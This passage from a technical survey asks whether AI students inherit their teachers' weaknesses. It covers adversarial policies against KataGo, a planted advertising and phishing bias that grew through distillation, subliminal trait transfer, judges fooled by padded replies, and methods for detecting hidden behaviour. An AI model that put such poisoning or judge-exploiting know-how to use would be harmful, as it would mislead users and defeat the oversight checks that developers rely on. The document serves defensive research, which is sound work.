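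Real failures would often do less damage. When one of ten copies gets a date wrong, the copy that combines the answers may detect the mistake or may not need the date. An adversarial answer is more dangerous because its wording, like a prompt injection, can mislead the copy that reads it, and that copy may then produce text that misleads the next. The copies share their weights, so text that misleads one will probably mislead the others. However, FAR.AI point out that recognising an exploit may be easier than producing one, in which case the copies could catch it. They offer the whole argument as a possibility and report no experiment on it.

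### Outvoting failures that happen by chance

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano had already divided this problem into copies that fail by chance and inputs that make every copy fail. He asks whether a group of copies stays "corrigible", meaning that each one behaves cooperatively and helps people notice and correct mistakes.

Reliability amplification deals with the chance failures by combining several copies into a group that fails less often than any member. In the simplest case, three copies answer and the majority wins. If each fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the vote fails with probability

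$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3$$

which is 0.03% when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. If each of the ten sub-answers comes from a vote like this, the final answer fails about 0.3% of the time instead of 9.6%. The next round then starts from a lower rate than the last one did, and errors shrink along the chain.

This procedure reduces errors only if the initial failure rate $\varepsilon$ is below about 3.5%. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, it gives a final failure rate of 7.0%, so errors grow despite the voting.

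The copies must also fail independently. Random failures may be independent, but three copies of one model will often make the same mistake on the same question, and voting can't correct it.

The sound copies must also be able to recognise one another's good answers. That is easy for arithmetic, where correct answers match. An open question may have a hundred acceptable answers, and three sound copies may give three different ones. For such cases, Christiano suggested letting the copies discuss the question and then vote on each other's proposals. This assumes that a faulty copy is no cleverer than the others, since a much more capable one could persuade them to vote for a bad answer.

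### Attacks that fool every copy

Christiano uses the term "attack" for an input that makes a copy fail consistently. For example, a clever argument might persuade a copy to sabotage the group's work, and showing the same argument to ten copies would persuade all ten. Security amplification tries to make a group harder to attack than its members by ensuring that no member ever sees the whole input.

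The group repeatedly breaks a question into simpler ones until they are too simple to divide. Let $k_0$ be the complexity of these simplest questions and $k_A$ the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy. If $k_A$ is larger than $k_0$, the group can cut any attack into pieces that are each too simple to work. A successful attack on the group must then be more complex than $k_A$. Building a group out of such groups raises the required complexity again.

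Christiano says the argument needs a way to divide questions. He proposes meta-execution, in which no copy has to consider anything as complex as the original question, but he has acknowledged that it can't provide security by itself. Dividing everything also reduces ability. If no translator in a group can read a whole sentence, the group will translate it badly, and after enough rounds it may only be able to recommend a dictionary.

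The argument also needs a measure of complexity. Christiano uses

$$k(Q)=-\log_2\mu(Q)$$

where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that someone picking questions at random, by any method that isn't malicious, would pick $Q$. A question that turns up once in a thousand picks has a complexity of about 10 bits. He expects a better definition to replace this one.

Then the pieces have to be simpler than the whole. Half the time, the random picker takes some question and chooses one of its sub-questions. If each question has $N$ sub-questions, and a sub-question $Q'$ can arise from any of the questions $Q_i$, then

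$$\mu(Q')\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\mu(Q_i)$$

So $Q'$ is simpler than the question it came from as long as that question makes up less than $1/(2N)$ of the sum. With 16 sub-questions, a reader who sees only $Q'$ must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. "When did it happen?" easily meets this condition because it could come from thousands of questions about history, but a sub-question that repeats most of the original would not.

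The simplest questions also have to be safe. Christiano was thinking of a careful human expert. He estimates that ten people could write and test about two million questions a year, which might be as informative as 100 million random ones if they made some effort to look for trouble. He would be fairly comfortable if 100 million questions contained no attack, but he would not rely on there being none among $10^{30}$. This premise looks much weaker for language models, since the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested accepted even a single punctuation mark, one of the simplest possible inputs, as a correct answer.

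Finally, the well-behaved copies must also behave well as a group, and Christiano considers it an open question whether they would. Some ideas might become dominant only because they spread easily among the copies. The group could also go wrong through a series of innocent steps, for example by asking what the user wants and then what behaviour would best achieve it.

Both kinds of amplification act on the teacher, so at best they lower $r$. The student still learns from a finite set of the group's answers, and its training can introduce weaknesses that no copy in the group had. Such a chain would therefore need a separate way to keep $n$ small.

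### Search as the teacher in Go

The strongest programs for the board game Go are the closest working example. As FAR.AI points out, they repeat a cycle of amplification and distillation much like the one in IDA.

KataGo, the strongest Go program anyone can download, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search then explores many continuations, guided by these suggestions and estimates, and usually finds better moves than the network does alone. KataGo plays games against itself this way, and the network trains to predict the search's moves and each game's winner. The network with search is thus the teacher, and the next version of the network is the student. By 2022, this cycle had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on one graphics processor and had produced a program far stronger than any human player.

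Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights.

The first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against the network without search, but a search of only 32 positions was enough to stop it. The researchers then blocked this attack with a fixed rule and trained the attacker again. The new attack led KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. The attacker then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not protect the ring until it was too late. This "cyclic" attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took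 less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacking program otherwise plays so badly that most amateurs can beat it.

More search reduced the weakness but did not remove it. The attack still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions for every move. The theory of security amplification may explain why. The method relies on each piece of a problem being simpler than the whole, but the pieces of a Go search are later positions in the same game. Most of them still contain the ring, so the network misjudges them too. Because one network makes all ten million evaluations, they tend to share the same error. The next network trains on the search's choices, so its training does not correct for dangers the search missed.

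### Nine rounds of repair

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against the cyclic attack.

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions that contained the attack, and later raised that share to a few tenths of a per cent. The resulting networks never lost to the original attacker.

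For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the defending network played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then a new attacker trained against the improved defender. When they could search, the defenders soon won more than 95% of their games against the attackers they had trained on.

The table shows how attackers that trained after each defence performed. The search column gives the number of positions the defender examined per move.

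| Defending network | New attack | Search | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the same series of attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

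The new gift attack leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from taking one back. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and the latest cyclic attack to the training games in February 2024, but another cyclic attack beat the network released that May.

Attacking still took much less computing than defending. The gift attack used 6% of the computing that had gone into its target, and the separately trained attack in the last row used less than 5%. The nine rounds of training did make the network harder to beat when it searched a lot.

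All the cyclic attacks look much alike to a person, and a novice can learn to defend against them. The defending networks learned each variant without learning the general idea. In the formula's terms, they fixed their weaknesses to the attacks they had seen, so the exploitable share looked small until someone changed the set of attacks.

The series also shows that a weak attacker can make a repair look successful. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, so a developer who stopped at round five or six might have thought the problem was solved. The final attacker beat those defenders, and Tseng and colleagues conclude from this that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

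These results are weaker evidence about inheritance. Each defender started from the weights of the one before, so a weakness could persist without passing through any training data. Other Go programs also have the weakness. Wang and colleagues report that human experts can use the cyclic strategy to beat several superhuman programs. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Cyclic attacks also beat the transformer program.

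With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play itself is the likely cause. A program that only plays against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake. If so, each new program develops the blind spot afresh, which would mean a large $n$ and not a large $r$. Win rates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. Training two new networks from random weights, one on games by the original KataGo and one on games by a hardened version, would help to separate them.

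### A planted bias that grew

In one set of experiments, students showed an unwanted behaviour more often than their teachers. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, studied an attacker who can add a few examples to a teacher's training data but controls nothing else. The examples were good answers with a short advertisement for "Gibble", an invented shop.

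In the targeted case, the attacker wanted advertisements only in summaries of product reviews. The researchers placed 25 summaries with advertisements among the 10,000 examples used to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. That teacher then wrote the training answers for a smaller Gemma model. In the untargeted case, the attacker wanted advertisements everywhere and planted 50 examples from a range of tasks. The table gives the share of answers with an advertisement, averaged over three runs. Clean teachers and their students never produced advertisements.

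| Case | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, review summaries | 69.4% (±9.8) | 76.9% (±7.2) |
| Targeted, other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Untargeted, tasks the student trained on | 69.2% (±5.2) | 73.6% (±4.0) |
| Untargeted, tasks new to both models | 5.6% (±2.8) | 33.4% (±6.1) |

The rise from 69.4% to 76.9% is smaller than the spread between runs, so it would mean little by itself. But the student also had the higher rate in three other model pairs, two of them across model families, and with all five other planted behaviours, including phishing links and insecure code. The growth on new tasks is far too large to be noise. In one cross-family pair, the rate rose from 1.6% to 46.8%.

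The share of advertisements in each model's training data probably explains much of this. In the untargeted case, advertisements appeared in 0.5% of the teacher's training examples but in about 69% of the answers it generated to train the student. Because those answers covered ten different tasks, the student would plausibly learn to include advertising in answers to any question.

Clean students produced no advertisements, so $n$ is zero and $r$ is about 6 on the new tasks. The formula breaks down if $r$ stays that high, because a second step would take the share past 100%. So $r$ must fall as the behaviour spreads. Chaudhari and colleagues measured a single step from teacher to student, and it is unknown whether a third model would advertise even more.

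Filtering would have to catch the planted examples without knowing what to look for. The poisoned answers were more predictable than ordinary ones by a standard measure, and a judge model gave them the same bias scores as clean answers. The models' results on general knowledge tests also hardly changed.

But somebody deliberately poisoned this teacher with examples that all taught one consistent habit, and the teacher displayed that habit on ordinary inputs, where the student could copy it. Accidental fragility isn't a consistent habit, and it seldom shows in a teacher's answers to ordinary questions. The standard backdoors that De Muri and colleagues studied mostly failed to reach students for a similar reason. The advertising is also not subliminal learning, because anyone reading the data could see it.

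### Model collapse and keeping real data

A chain of models can also deteriorate without a fragile teacher or outside interference. Model collapse is the decline that occurs when generative models are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* reports that common patterns usually become more common, rare ones disappear, and the output grows more uniform. This can happen within a few rounds.

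Sampling alone can remove rare phrases from a chain of models. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of all texts and each model trains on 100 texts from the model before. The chance that none of the 100 contains the phrase is 37%. If that happens, a model that reproduces its training data perfectly will never write the phrase, and neither will any later model in the chain. Real models also add errors, because no network can represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best weights. In a simplified model of a language generator that trains only on synthetic text, the chain eventually produces the same output forever.

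The training data for each round can be written as a mixture,

$$\mathcal{D}_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0+\lambda_t\,p_t$$

where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the human data, $p_t$ is the output of the current model and $\lambda_t$ is the synthetic share. If half of the 100 texts always come from people, a lost phrase has about a 40% chance of returning in every round. This is why adding synthetic data to the real data works better than replacing it. Several studies in the review found that keeping enough real data limits collapse, and theory puts an upper bound on $\lambda_t$ that depends on the task. The review also cites evidence that even a small synthetic share can start a collapse, so there is no single safe proportion.

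Loss of diversity (collapse) and inherited fragility are different problems, and a model can have either without the other. A developer has to test for them differently because collapse appears in the range of a model's outputs and in its performance on rare cases, while fragility appears only under attack. Ordinary training on real photographs already produces fragile networks, so keeping real data can't cure fragility.

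The two problems occur together when the rare cases are attacks. If a developer repeatedly retrains an attack generator on its own successful attacks, unusual attacks may disappear from its output, and the models trained against it will then no longer be trained on them. Keeping old attacks in the training data prevents this loss. In the nine rounds of Go training, each defender's data included games from all the earlier rounds, and the defenders kept beating the old attackers, but they lost to new attackers, whose games could not have been in the earlier rounds.

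## Safeguards and the evidence for them

A developer can apply safeguards to the teacher before it generates any data, to the data, to the training process or to the finished student. Most safeguards stop only one kind of error, so the right choice depends on which error is likely.

### Choosing and testing the teacher

The simplest safeguard is to test a teacher on the kind of input it will label. A teacher that labels only unaltered photographs can pass this test even if it is vulnerable to attacks. A teacher that labels attacked images should be tested on attacks against a student like the one it will train. A judge model should be tested on padded and empty replies, since both have fooled judges that performed well on ordinary replies.

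The main expense of auditing a teacher's labels is human labelling. If people check $n$ randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, the true error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so 300 correct labels put it below about 1%. This check can miss rare failures, gaps in the data and hidden traits. It also doesn't detect the harm that a confident, accurate teacher can do to a small student. The teacher's entropy is a better guide to that harm.

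To defend against subliminal learning in language models, a developer can also pick a teacher built on a different base model from the student's. The gradient argument for hidden transfer doesn't apply to models that start from different weights.

Experiments with number sequences mostly support this. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers, testing three favourite animals in each direction. The largest rise in any student's preference for its teacher's animal was 1.3 percentage points, and several preferences fell. A much larger dataset produced some transfer in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). After training on a million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, a Llama student named cats in a few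 per cent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data named them in 57% to 80%. Each setting had only one run, but the gap between the two students is large.

Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's offers less protection in ordinary use than experiments with number data suggest. Most teachers generate natural language, and earlier studies cited in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that traits pass between model families more readily through natural language than through numbers.

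It gives even less protection against shared jailbreaks, which don't depend on common starting weights. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), another version of the paper by Angell and colleagues, attributes them to similar internal representations, which separately trained models can also develop. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that earlier attacks built on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 45% of the time on Claude-1 and GPT-4, and more than 85% on GPT-3.5, although these models were trained separately from the open ones. The models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

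Training on such a teacher's answers could even add failures that the student and teacher share, as in Angell and colleagues' distillation experiments between model families. It can also cause a style mismatch, which is probably why GPT-5's answers protected a Llama student so poorly.

### People, programs and models as checkers

After generating the data, a developer can check each example and discard the bad ones. Developers already use all three kinds of check in the table, but each misses different kinds of bad examples.

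| Checker | Errors it can stop | Errors it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Wrong or harmful answers that a careful reader would notice | Patterns nobody thinks to look for, and hidden traits | Time for every example |
| A program, such as a compiler, unit test or proof checker | Answers that fail an exact test | Faults outside the test, such as insecure code that gives the right output | Writing the tests, which is possible only for some tasks |
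| Another model | Visible errors in very large datasets | Inputs that fool the checking model | Computing, plus human labels to measure its error rate |

Human readers can approve every example and still miss what the examples have in common. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that was trained on bird names and then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century when asked about unrelated things. The researchers who trained it had overlooked that the names were archaic. A persuasive answer cannot sway an exact test, but the test covers only what its programmer specified. Neither human review nor exact tests can find an attack that is missing from the data.

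### How good a filter must be

Choosing a good answer is often easier than producing one. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how accurate the choice has to be. Let $p$ be the share of generated answers that are wrong, $\phi$ the chance that the filter keeps a right answer and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. After filtering, right answers make up a share of the original data equal to $(1-p)\phi$, and wrong ones $p\psi$. The right answers are in the majority when

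$$p < p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

Feng and colleagues proved that, for a simple two-class classifier with unlimited data, the student becomes perfect when $p$, the share of wrong answers before filtering, is below a threshold $p_\star$, and wrong every time when $p$ is above it. Without a filter, $p_\star$ is 0.5. A filter that keeps 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones raises it to 0.9, so the student could learn the right rule even if most answers were wrong before filtering.

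This result depends on the filter's error rates staying the same for the data in question. Applying the formula to the earlier measurements of the safety judge WildGuard gives a $p_\star$ of about 0.98 for ordinary replies. When harmless text was added around the replies, WildGuard accepted everything and $p_\star$ fell to 0.5, the same as having no filter. The theorem also assumes that the filter's decisions on different examples are independent, and an attacker who repeats one successful trick would violate that assumption.

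Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a harder task, predicting the eigenvalues of a five-by-five matrix, which are numbers that summarise how the matrix transforms space. Their generator learned from 200,000 correct examples and predicted the eigenvalues of 20.2% of new matrices to within 1%. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time. The candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time, so the generator could often produce a good answer but not identify it.

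New networks then trained on the generator's answers. With 10 million unfiltered answers, 50 times the generator's training set, the new network did worse than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled the new network's accuracy. With an imperfect filter, new networks began to outperform the generator at a $p_\star$ of about 0.65, which in this experiment meant keeping every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. The two-class formula would have required about 0.8. Wrong eigenvalues probably do less harm because they differ from one another, whereas all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same.

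In a second test, Feng and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model to summarise news using an eighth of a human-written dataset, then had it summarise all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human versions, and a model trained on these did better than one trained on the entire human dataset. When they used Llama-3 as a filter to select the summaries instead, the results were about as good as choosing at random, although Llama-3 was the better summariser. Llama-2 was better than Llama-3 at selecting from the summaries Llama-2 had written. A developer should therefore measure a filter's error rates on the teacher's output instead of choosing the most capable model.

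These experiments measured ordinary performance and did not attack the student models. The results therefore support filtering as a remedy for wrong answers, but its effect on robustness remains untested.

### Reading a hidden trait from the data

Filters that read examples one at a time can't stop subliminal learning, because each example looks harmless. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the trait in the dataset as a whole. Suppose a teacher wrote the data under a hidden instruction $s^*$, such as "you love cats". For any other instruction $s$, the same model's average error in predicting the data is

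$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)$$

The second term is never negative, and it is zero when $s=s^*$. Under mild conditions no other instruction makes it zero, so finding the instruction that best predicts the data would reveal the trait.

Searching every possible sentence is impossible, so the SALVE method first trains a "soft prompt", a list of numbers that replaces the instruction and can be adjusted by gradient descent. It then has the model put that prompt into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the versions that predict the data best. A typical search scores up to 768 partial prompts on 256 examples each.

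Given number sequences from teachers instructed to love one of four animals, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. LARGO, the method it builds on, did so in 7. The other standard methods never did, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples and proposed instructions. When Hu and colleagues diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE could still identify the animal at about the same dilution levels at which the data still changed a student. It was much less reliable when the researchers had altered the teacher's internal activations instead of instructing it.

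Another experiment used real preference data, in which each example pairs a better reply with a worse one. From 740,000 pairs, a small model selected 25,000 that slightly favoured one trait, either flattery or malice. Training on the selected pairs increased that trait in all five student models, four of which were unrelated to the selecting model. For almost all of the students, at least one SALVE run produced an instruction that revealed the trait. This experiment is another reason not to rely on a different base model as a safeguard.

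SALVE sometimes found a trait in data that had not changed the student. Adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, in both training and testing, then brought out the trait in Llama models that had shown little of it. A student that seems unaffected is therefore weak evidence that its data are clean.

SALVE needs access to a model's internals and a trait that a short instruction can express, such as a fondness for cats. Accidental fragility consists of many unrelated mistakes, and there may be no instruction that describes them.

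In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) showed that a developer could predict hidden transfer in a small digit-recognition network before training the student. Madl computed the first weight change that the data would cause in the student, then measured the angle between this change and the one that had given the teacher its skill. The angle predicted how the students ranked by later transfer, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

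The prediction did not carry over to language models. Even after Madl removed a commercial name from the training targets, the student's average probability of producing it rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its starting value. The information had passed through words that the model represents similarly. A developer can detect this change in the finished student and edit it out. But a tendency to agree with users' false beliefs reached the student at about 63% of the teacher's strength, and four audits failed to detect it in two model families. A fragile model resembles the second case more than the first, because its failures also depend on the input.

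### Keeping what several sources agree on

A developer who buys data from several suppliers can remove some hidden traits without identifying them. Narang and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a base model on each supplier's dataset. The copies then jointly write new answers to all the prompts, and a fresh student trains on those answers.

At every token, the copies combine their probabilities. The simplest rule gives each possible token $v$ the lowest probability that any copy gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

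$$\pi(v)\;\propto\;\min_i \pi_i(v)$$

Suppose the base model gives a brand name a probability of 0.10, and one of two suppliers has hidden advertising in its data. The copy of the model trained on that data raises the probability to 0.60, while the other copy leaves it at 0.10. Averaging the two gives 0.35, which keeps half the increase. Taking the minimum gives 0.10, which removes it. If both suppliers' data had raised the probability, to 0.60 and 0.50, the minimum would be 0.50 and the student would learn to favor the brand. A second rule starts from the base model's probability and applies only the smallest change that all copies make in the same direction.

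In the subliminal test, data from each of two suppliers taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but one supplier's data also carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other's for eagles. The student trained on the agreed answers ended 86.17% of its replies with a joke, and its preference for the two animals rose by only 0.55 percentage points in total. In another test, four copies all learned to classify users' requests, and up to three also learned to give bad medical advice. The students classified 86.4% to 87.5% of requests correctly, compared with 65.8% for the base model, and gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of medical answers.

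Requiring every copy to agree can also remove something useful. When only three of four datasets taught the joke, requiring all four copies to agree removed it. Requiring any three to agree restored it in 104 of 128 replies. But in the medical test, the same three-copy rule let through bad advice in 36 of 80 answers when three copies had learned it.

The method assumes that the developer knows which supplier provided each example and that more suppliers teach the useful behaviour than teach any one harmful behaviour. One attacker posing as several suppliers would violate the second assumption. In the medical test, the copies within each group differed only in their random seeds, so the test provides little evidence about independently collected data. No one has tested the method against suppliers who know the rule and design their data to evade it.

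Consensus does little to correct fragility that was already in the base model. Every copy starts with the same weakness, so the copies are likely to give the same wrong response to an attack. When they disagree, the second rule falls back by design on the base model, which has that weakness too. The method also requires one extra fine-tuned model per supplier, and all of these models must run for every token of the new dataset. The finished student takes no more compute to run than any other.

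### Limiting pressure on a fallible judge

During training on images, trusting a fixed teacher only partly and weighting its guidance by its uncertainty can limit the harm it does, and keeping real data protects diversity along a chain of models. A judge needs different safeguards, because training can push the student toward replies that exploit the judge's errors.

FAR.AI proposes "fault-tolerant alignment", which means designing the process to tolerate such errors, much as computer security limits what a compromised program can do. Its four proposals concern "helpers", meaning both judges that provide training rewards and tools that only test a model. FAR.AI published the proposals as suggestions, without experiments to show how well they work.

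| Proposal | Error it should limit | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate testing tools from the model and never train on their results | A model that learns to pass the test | Failures the tool can't detect in the first place | The results can't guide further training |
| Use several helpers of different kinds | A failure that fools only some of them | A weakness they all share | More computing and more false alarms |
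| Put less optimisation pressure on the judge | Replies selected because they fool the judge | Bad answers already common in the data | Smaller gains in performance |
| Return the model to an earlier checkpoint after updating the judge | Damage from an exploit the judge now recognises | Exploits nobody has found | Repeated training |

It is hard to keep a final test isolated from training. FAR.AI points out that if an expensive model fails the test, the developer will probably adjust the training and try again. The developer is then using the test results to choose a model, and after enough attempts, one may pass by exploiting the test.

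One way to reduce pressure is to have the student imitate good examples, but this limits it to roughly their level. A less restrictive option is to sample $N$ replies from an imitation-trained model and keep the one the judge prefers. This makes any given reply at most $N$ times as likely as before. If a reply that fools the judge has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, choosing the best of 16 raises that to at most 16 in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can make such a reply the model's usual answer. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but the penalty only discourages this change.

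Resetting lets developers correct a judge that missed an exploit and continue from a version of the student that had not yet learned it. Without resets, the judge must recognise the exploit the first time, before the student learns to rely on it. FAR.AI adds that comparing students trained with the old and new judges could reveal exploits, since a large difference in their behaviour would be worth investigating. The Go experiments suggest a limit, because networks repaired against known attacks still lost to new ones.

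### Three judges with one blind spot

Using several judges reduces misses only if the judges don't all miss the same replies. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of harmful replies, and a reply gets through only if all three miss it. If their errors are independent, $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of harmful replies get through. If they miss exactly the same replies, 10% get through, as with a single judge.

In the next table, each judge misses 10% overall. Some replies fool all three judges for a common reason, and the remaining errors are independent. When these shared failures make up 1% of replies, joint misses are about eleven times as common as they would be if all errors were independent, although three judges still do much better than one.

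| Harmful replies that fool all three for a common reason | Total that all three miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

These are averages over a fixed set of replies, but an attacker would look for the overlap and use it every time. FAR.AI makes the same objection to its own proposal, noting that attacks often transfer between models and that an attacker can combine attacks aimed at different models.

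Two models can share a weakness even when an attack trained against one rarely transfers to the other. A program trained to beat the Go program KataGo won only about 3% of its games against two other strong Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. But a human player on the research team adapted its strategy to Leela Zero within a few games and then won often.

Helpers that work in different ways, such as an exact test of an answer and an inspection of the model's internals, should miss fewer of the same cases. But Madl's four audits used different methods and all missed the same behaviour. A developer can only know how much the helpers' misses overlap by measuring it, which takes many examples. Even if the helpers jointly missed none of 3,000 independently chosen harmful replies, the developer could conclude only that they would probably all miss fewer than 0.1% of replies of that kind.

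Adding judges also increases false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies and one flag is enough for rejection, three independent judges together reject 14.3% of them.

### Inspecting the finished student

Hidden traits that get past the data checks may still be visible in the student's weights. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use the fact that a teacher's trait should affect everything it writes, while the skills in its data vary from task to task. They fine-tune copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and record each copy's weight change. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how the changes vary, their estimate of the trait's direction is

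$$\hat u\;\propto\;S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

When the trait and skills vary independently, the method divides each one's average by its variance. Suppose a trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01, while a skill has an average of 5 and a variance of 4. The skill is five times larger than the trait in the plain average, but after the division the trait is 100 and the skill is 1.25.

The researchers tested this with ten kinds of data from teachers with a preference for a particular animal, estimating the direction from nine and removing it from a student trained on the tenth. Some settings removed the preference while preserving task performance. When the researchers pushed the same edit several times further than removal required, the student mentioned the animal in reply to unrelated questions, so an investigator could identify the trait without knowing what to look for.

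The method assumes that the trait appears consistently, that the tasks don't require it and that the datasets differ enough. A weakness that appears only under attack may violate the first assumption. The method also requires one training run per dataset. All the tests used one Qwen model with small LoRA updates, and none involved a backdoor.

The method of Amjith and colleagues needs neither the training data nor several students. It compares a student's LoRA update with directions that the base model associates with particular words, so it suits traits that a word can name. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai look for hidden behaviour whose trigger is unknown. They train a public model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activations on harmless text, then search for prompts on which the two models still differ. They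 report that this reliably exposed hidden behaviour in their own models and in models from other developers. The method requires a suitable public model and access to the suspect model's activations. It would probably miss weaknesses that both models share, which often include ordinary jailbreaks.

### A proposed test for inherited failures

These inspections look for planted or hidden behaviour. To find out whether a student has inherited its teacher's accidental failures, a developer has to attack both models and compare the student with a suitable control. The proposed design below combines parts of earlier experiments and has not been validated as a whole.

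1. Train several students on the teacher's data. Train an equal number of control students from the same starting weights, with the same inputs and method, but with labels from people or an independent teacher. Match the two sets of labels for accuracy on ordinary inputs, so that a general difference in quality can't explain the result.
2. Search for attacks using only the teacher. Keep those that make it fail repeatedly, and fix the list before testing any student. Make a second list in the same way using an unrelated model.
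3. Try both lists on every student. The second list shows whether the teacher's students are simply weaker against all transferred attacks.
4. Search for fresh attacks on each student with the same methods and computing budget, including at least one method that played no part in training.
5. Have people check a sample of the outcomes without knowing which student produced them. The teacher must not act as the judge, since it could overlook failures that it shares with its students.

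Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher's attacks succeed in 40% of trials against its students and 25% against the controls, while the unrelated model's attacks succeed in 30% and 25%. The teacher's students are then 15 points more vulnerable than the controls to the teacher's attacks and 5 points more vulnerable to the unrelated model's attacks. The 10-point difference is evidence of failures specific to that teacher.

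The fresh attacks answer a separate question, so the two results can differ:

| Teacher's attacks, after subtracting general weakness | Fresh attacks | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Work better on its students | Work better on its students | Inherited failures, with lower robustness overall |
| Work better on its students | Work equally well on both | Inherited failures, without lower robustness overall |
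| Work equally well on both | Work better on its students | Lower robustness from another cause, such as poor coverage |
| Work equally well on both | Work equally well on both | No sign of inheritance under the attacks tested |

Testing one pair of students with thousands of similar attacks would give a misleadingly precise result, because training runs vary and attacks from the same search resemble each other. The analysis should compare results across training runs and different families of attack. With language models, it should also sample several replies to each attack.

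A negative result would apply only to the tested training method, since Dubiński and colleagues found that hidden transfer is sensitive to the exact set-up. If the test did find inherited failures, the next step would be to repeat it with one of the students as the teacher. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists whether traits persist over several rounds of distillation as an open question. The control students would help to separate inherited failures from those that each new training run creates.
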